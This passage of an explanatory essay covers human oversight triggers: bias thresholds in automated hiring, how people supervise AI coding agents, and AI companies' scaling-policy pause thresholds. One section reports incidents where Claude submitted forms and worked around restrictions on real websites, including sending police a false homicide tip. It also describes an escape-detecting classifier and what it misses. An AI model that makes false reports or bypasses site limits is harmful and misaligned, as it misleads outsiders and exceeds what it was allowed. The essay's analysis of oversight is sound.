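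The provider's instructions could instead forbid the recruiter to send any invitations if the rate for women is below 80% of the rate for men. US regulators have used this "four-fifths" rule of thumb since 1978. Here the rates are 3.75% and 14.2%, a ratio of about 26%, so she must stop. But with these numbers, about one fair ranking in five would also break the rule by chance, and recruiters would soon distrust it. A trigger of fewer than nine women in the top 40 would stop only about one fair ranking in 200 and would still catch this fault.

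With that trigger, the recruiter knows what to count and when to stop. If the list passes, the retailer can hardly call her careless for failing to notice bias in the totals. The retailer has somewhat less excuse for inaction, because an alarm is an obvious reason to consider suspending the system. The applicant gains evidence, because deployers must normally keep the system's logs for at least six months if they control them.

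A trigger based on ethnicity would be harder to use, because applications seldom state it and EU law restricts collecting data on it. The 2026 amendment allows deployers of high-risk systems to process such data in exceptional cases to detect bias, with strict safeguards, but doesn't require them to.

The trigger would miss a fault that hurt men and women equally. If the system ranked good applicants too low because it misread their job titles, the totals would look normal, and only someone who read the rejected applications would notice. The retailer could require the recruiter to read 20 of them at random in every round and record that she did. If the system had wrongly rejected 18 of the 360 people outside the top 40, she would have about a 65% chance of reading at least one of their applications.

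## Stopping AI agents and pausing AI development

The recruiter had one ranking to judge, but someone who supervises an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out long tasks by itself, may have hundreds of small decisions to judge in an afternoon. Suppose the water utility asks an agent to rewrite its dosing schedule, test the new version and order the chemicals. The agent could ask the operator's permission before every action of a certain type, such as changing a file or spending money. Or the operator could let it run, under instructions to watch it and step in if something goes wrong.

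An approval prompt gives a human overseer a bright-line rule for when she must review an AI agent's action, but no one has told her when she must refuse it. The agent waits for her answer, so it does not proceed if she does nothing. If she only monitors the agent, it keeps working unless she intervenes.

### How people supervise coding agents

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most detailed figures. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026, many of them with Claude Code, an agent that writes software. Claude Code asks before each action by default, but users can approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%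 for people who had used it around ten times.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent as they gain experience. New users check each step and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. That is plausible, but interruptions are weak evidence that people are watching for harm. People most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more correcting.

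Users who leave an agent's permission prompts on approve most of them. The newsletter Resilient Cyber puts the approval rate at 93%. Most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless, but they do learn to expect the next prompt to be harmless too.

Answering prompts also takes time. An operator who spends ten seconds on each of an agent's 500 actions will need nearly an hour and a half. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a prompt limited to irreversible actions would appear about four times in 500, and the operator could spend several minutes on each. But she would get no prompt for a long series of reversible edits that together ruin the dosing schedule. Somebody must also decide which actions are irreversible,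 and in Anthropic's study Claude decided.

Anthropic opposes laws that would make people approve every action, because it says they add friction without necessarily adding safety. It sells the agent and so gains from fewer interruptions, but the numbers support its argument. It would instead ask whether people can monitor and intervene effectively. Like the EU's general rules on oversight, this covers people's ability to intervene without settling when they must do so.

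Claude Code also stops by itself to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than people interrupted it. These questions work like a car's transition demand, and both fail when the system doesn't detect that it needs help.

### Why overseers of agents lose the ability to judge

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents erodes the skills that supervision needs. Users have to inspect the agent's work while trying to do their own. Plans, reasoning and results arrive faster than users can read them, and after enough prompts they stop paying close attention to what they approve. They then rely on shortcuts, as when experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

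Over time, the overseer also gets less practice at the work itself. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a machine can do, the less prepared its operator is for the rare cases that need her.

Mitchell and colleagues add a danger specific to AI. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate their systems, so if tired users approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, training may favour such summaries and make the next version of the agent harder to check.

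Their paper is a position paper, and the feedback loop is a hypothesis. Much of the evidence comes from older kinds of automation, users' own accounts, or tasks such as writing essays with a chatbot. They reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise. This difference is real, but it doesn't show how quickly or how far people's judgement declines.

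*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing agents, suggests that activity is a poor measure of oversight, so Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt more may not mean that they oversee better. The participants tested the agents' work and looked over the results, but they didn't run the particular check that would have revealed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially. There is little field evidence. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research uses artificial checking tasks or is purely conceptual.

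If Mitchell and colleagues are right, "watch and step in" is a bad instruction for a long shift because it relies on the operator to notice both the problem and her own fatigue. A prompt solves only the timing problem. Several of their remedies would work even when her judgement has failed. For example, an employer could plant known errors in the agent's output and give her a break or a different task if she misses one. This sets a bright-line trigger for relieving the overseer, so no one has to decide whether she looks tired. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could misuse the results of these tests to rate her performance.

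Prompts also change who looks responsible after an accident. If the new schedule poisons someone, the log will record that the operator clicked "approve", and a court may give little weight to the 300 harmless prompts she answered first. If she had been told only to watch, there would be no record of her approving it.

Another option is to let software answer most of the prompts, as Anthropic's "auto mode" does. The software developer Simon Willison thinks this is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but points out that it would not have prevented the action in 11% of cases.

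### Claude's unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic was the overseer in the incidents it disclosed on 9 October 2026 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. While its staff were testing or using Claude, the model submitted forms it should not have and worked around restrictions on real websites. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local government, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to have seen someone matching the description. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal, notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

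*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes Anthropic's supervision of its model tests. A classifier, a program that sorts behaviour into categories, checks for models that aggressively probe or try to escape a test environment, or that unexpectedly get internet access. When it finds one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. Other automated monitors scan the transcripts of recent tests.

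The classifier is a fast trigger, but it is designed to detect escape. A model that already has permission to use the web can fill in a form without escaping, so such a trigger could easily miss the false tip. Reading transcripts could catch the tip, but only after the police had received it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports that Claude sent the tip in July, that the Philadelphia police site marked it as spam, and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

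Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access in its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). KFBK News Radio's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026) reports that the company also promised better monitoring and more frequent reports.

The suspension is broader than it needs to be, since most tests on the live web presumably harm nobody. But Anthropic had just learned that its monitoring could take weeks to find a problem, and an instruction to watch more carefully would have relied on the same monitoring. A flat rule also makes sense because bad tests harm outsiders who never agreed to take part, while the suspension mostly makes Anthropic's own testing less realistic. Stopping every time was also better at the water plant than relying on an operator who missed most of the errors.

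However, the rule covers only evaluations. Some of the incidents happened while employees were using Claude for ordinary work, where a ban on web access would be much more disruptive. Anthropic still depends on noticing incidents in that setting.

### From a pledge to pause to public goals

An AI company also oversees its own research. Its equivalent of the stop button is to halt a model's training or withhold a finished model from the public. Since 2023, several companies have written if-then commitments that set out when they would do this or what safeguards they would add. Under these commitments, if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company must have certain protections in place.

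Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out "AI Safety Levels", each with its own safeguards. PC Gamer quotes its commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's progress outran its safety procedures. Anthropic defined only the early levels in detail and left the higher ones, where a pause was most likely to matter, largely undefined, so the commitment was less of a bright-line trigger than it sounds.

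Later versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* filled in some of the gaps. In March 2025, the company split its threshold for automated AI research in two. A model would cross the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate progress. Version 2.2, from May 2025, allowed Anthropic to release a model under its existing safeguards if it was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. So even in its stricter years, the policy combined fixed levels with an open standard.

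Version 3.0 went much further in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available by the time such trials ended. Where Anthropic couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it had added the safeguards as a precaution.

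The new version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It replaces some firm commitments with public goals that the company grades itself on. It also adds regular risk reports, with outside review in certain circumstances. Semafor described the change as the end of a "binary trigger" and of the pledge to pause. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word.

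### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

One threshold still includes a number. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, AI has "dramatically" accelerated research if progress has doubled and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling means making two years' normal progress in one, so if a model's effective scale normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold. Models that could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost would also meet the threshold.

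A factor of two looks as easy to check as a speed limit, but each part of the definition leaves something to decide.

| Part of the threshold | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|
| Anthropic must "observe or expect" the doubling | How confident an expectation has to be |
| The doubling is in "aggregate capabilities" | Which tests to combine, and whose models to include |
| The comparison is with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed significantly | When AI's contribution became significant |
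| Automation is plausibly a substantial cause | How to separate it from extra staff and computing power |

A threshold based on doubling researchers' productivity would be met much earlier than one based on doubling the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that progress also depends on computing power for training models and running experiments. On simple assumptions, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast to double the pace of progress, and perhaps ten times as fast to sustain the new pace.

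After an eleven-week investigation at Anthropic between August and October, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a main estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, based on a combined index of test scores. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

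The estimate of 1.9 is strictly below the threshold of two, but if the interval is read loosely as a spread of probabilities around 1.9, there is something like a 40% chance that the true figure is above two. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations.

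Anthropic had reached a different conclusion in August, when it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version that METR was allowed to read, which gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup and allowed that the true figure might plausibly be higher. From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said they might already have crossed the threshold. METR wrote the review in November, with several more months of data, so hindsight could have influenced it. The 1.97 figure is good evidence against this, because Anthropic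 had the underlying figures in August.

On 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amended filing for its planned sale of shares. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The word "expect" makes the threshold more cautious by letting a company act before the danger arrives. It also let Anthropic accept that it had met the threshold without conceding that its August report was wrong.

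Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Its plans for that point include ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of its AI development, tests of Claude's behaviour and risk reports with outside review. The policy is voluntary, so the main penalty for ignoring it is a loss of trust. Investors can sue a company over a false statement in a share filing, but a company that described its progress accurately could keep going.

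### Whether companies should bind themselves

Commercial pressure is the best reason to fix a threshold in advance. In the water-plant model, an operator intervenes too late if she loses a lot by stopping the system and bears little of the harm from leaving it on. An AI company is in an extreme version of that position, because it would immediately lose sales and ground to competitors by pausing, while most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. Even honest managers will find it easy to interpret an ambiguous test in their own favour.

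Anthropic replies that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would set the pace. An executive told TIME, as quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". This argument applies to any unilateral commitment, whether vague or precise. A company could answer it with a precise promise to pause if named rivals do. Anthropic has made some commitments that depend on its competitors, but they apply only where it "can be confident" that the others are doing the same, which still requires judgement.

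Fixed thresholds also give outsiders something to check. METR (2026) had already reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. In November, METR could argue about whether 1.97 was closer to "two" or to "less than two" only because the policy specified a number. If Anthropic had promised to act when acceleration became "concerning", METR would have had little to test. The redactions limit this advantage, since everyone else has to rely on METR's account of most of the evidence.

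One argument against fixed thresholds is that the measurements behind them are too uncertain. An estimate that ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis is a poor trigger for something as expensive as a pause, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. Another is that the technology changes quickly. When Anthropic wrote its first policy, language models were essentially chat programs, and by early 2026 they were browsing the web and running code. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* accepts that vague policies leave room for motivated reasoning, but warns that binding ones can commit a company to things that turn out not to be good for safety.

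A company that crosses a poorly chosen threshold without causing harm will be tempted to move the threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects AI companies to do this, and wants them to honour their thresholds even when they think a crossing shouldn't count. Pilots who land safely after ignoring the go-around rule show how quickly such exceptions can become normal. But his case for honouring thresholds is easier to accept when crossing one leads to an outside review than when it means stopping work for months over a doubtful measurement.

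Anthropic's policy suggests a compromise of adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder consequences. For example, an outside review could begin whenever a named index showed progress at 1.5 times the old rate. METR's main estimate of 1.9 would have triggered that review, but its estimate of 1.4, which included other companies' models, would not have. The drafter would therefore have to specify whose models count before anyone had seen the results.
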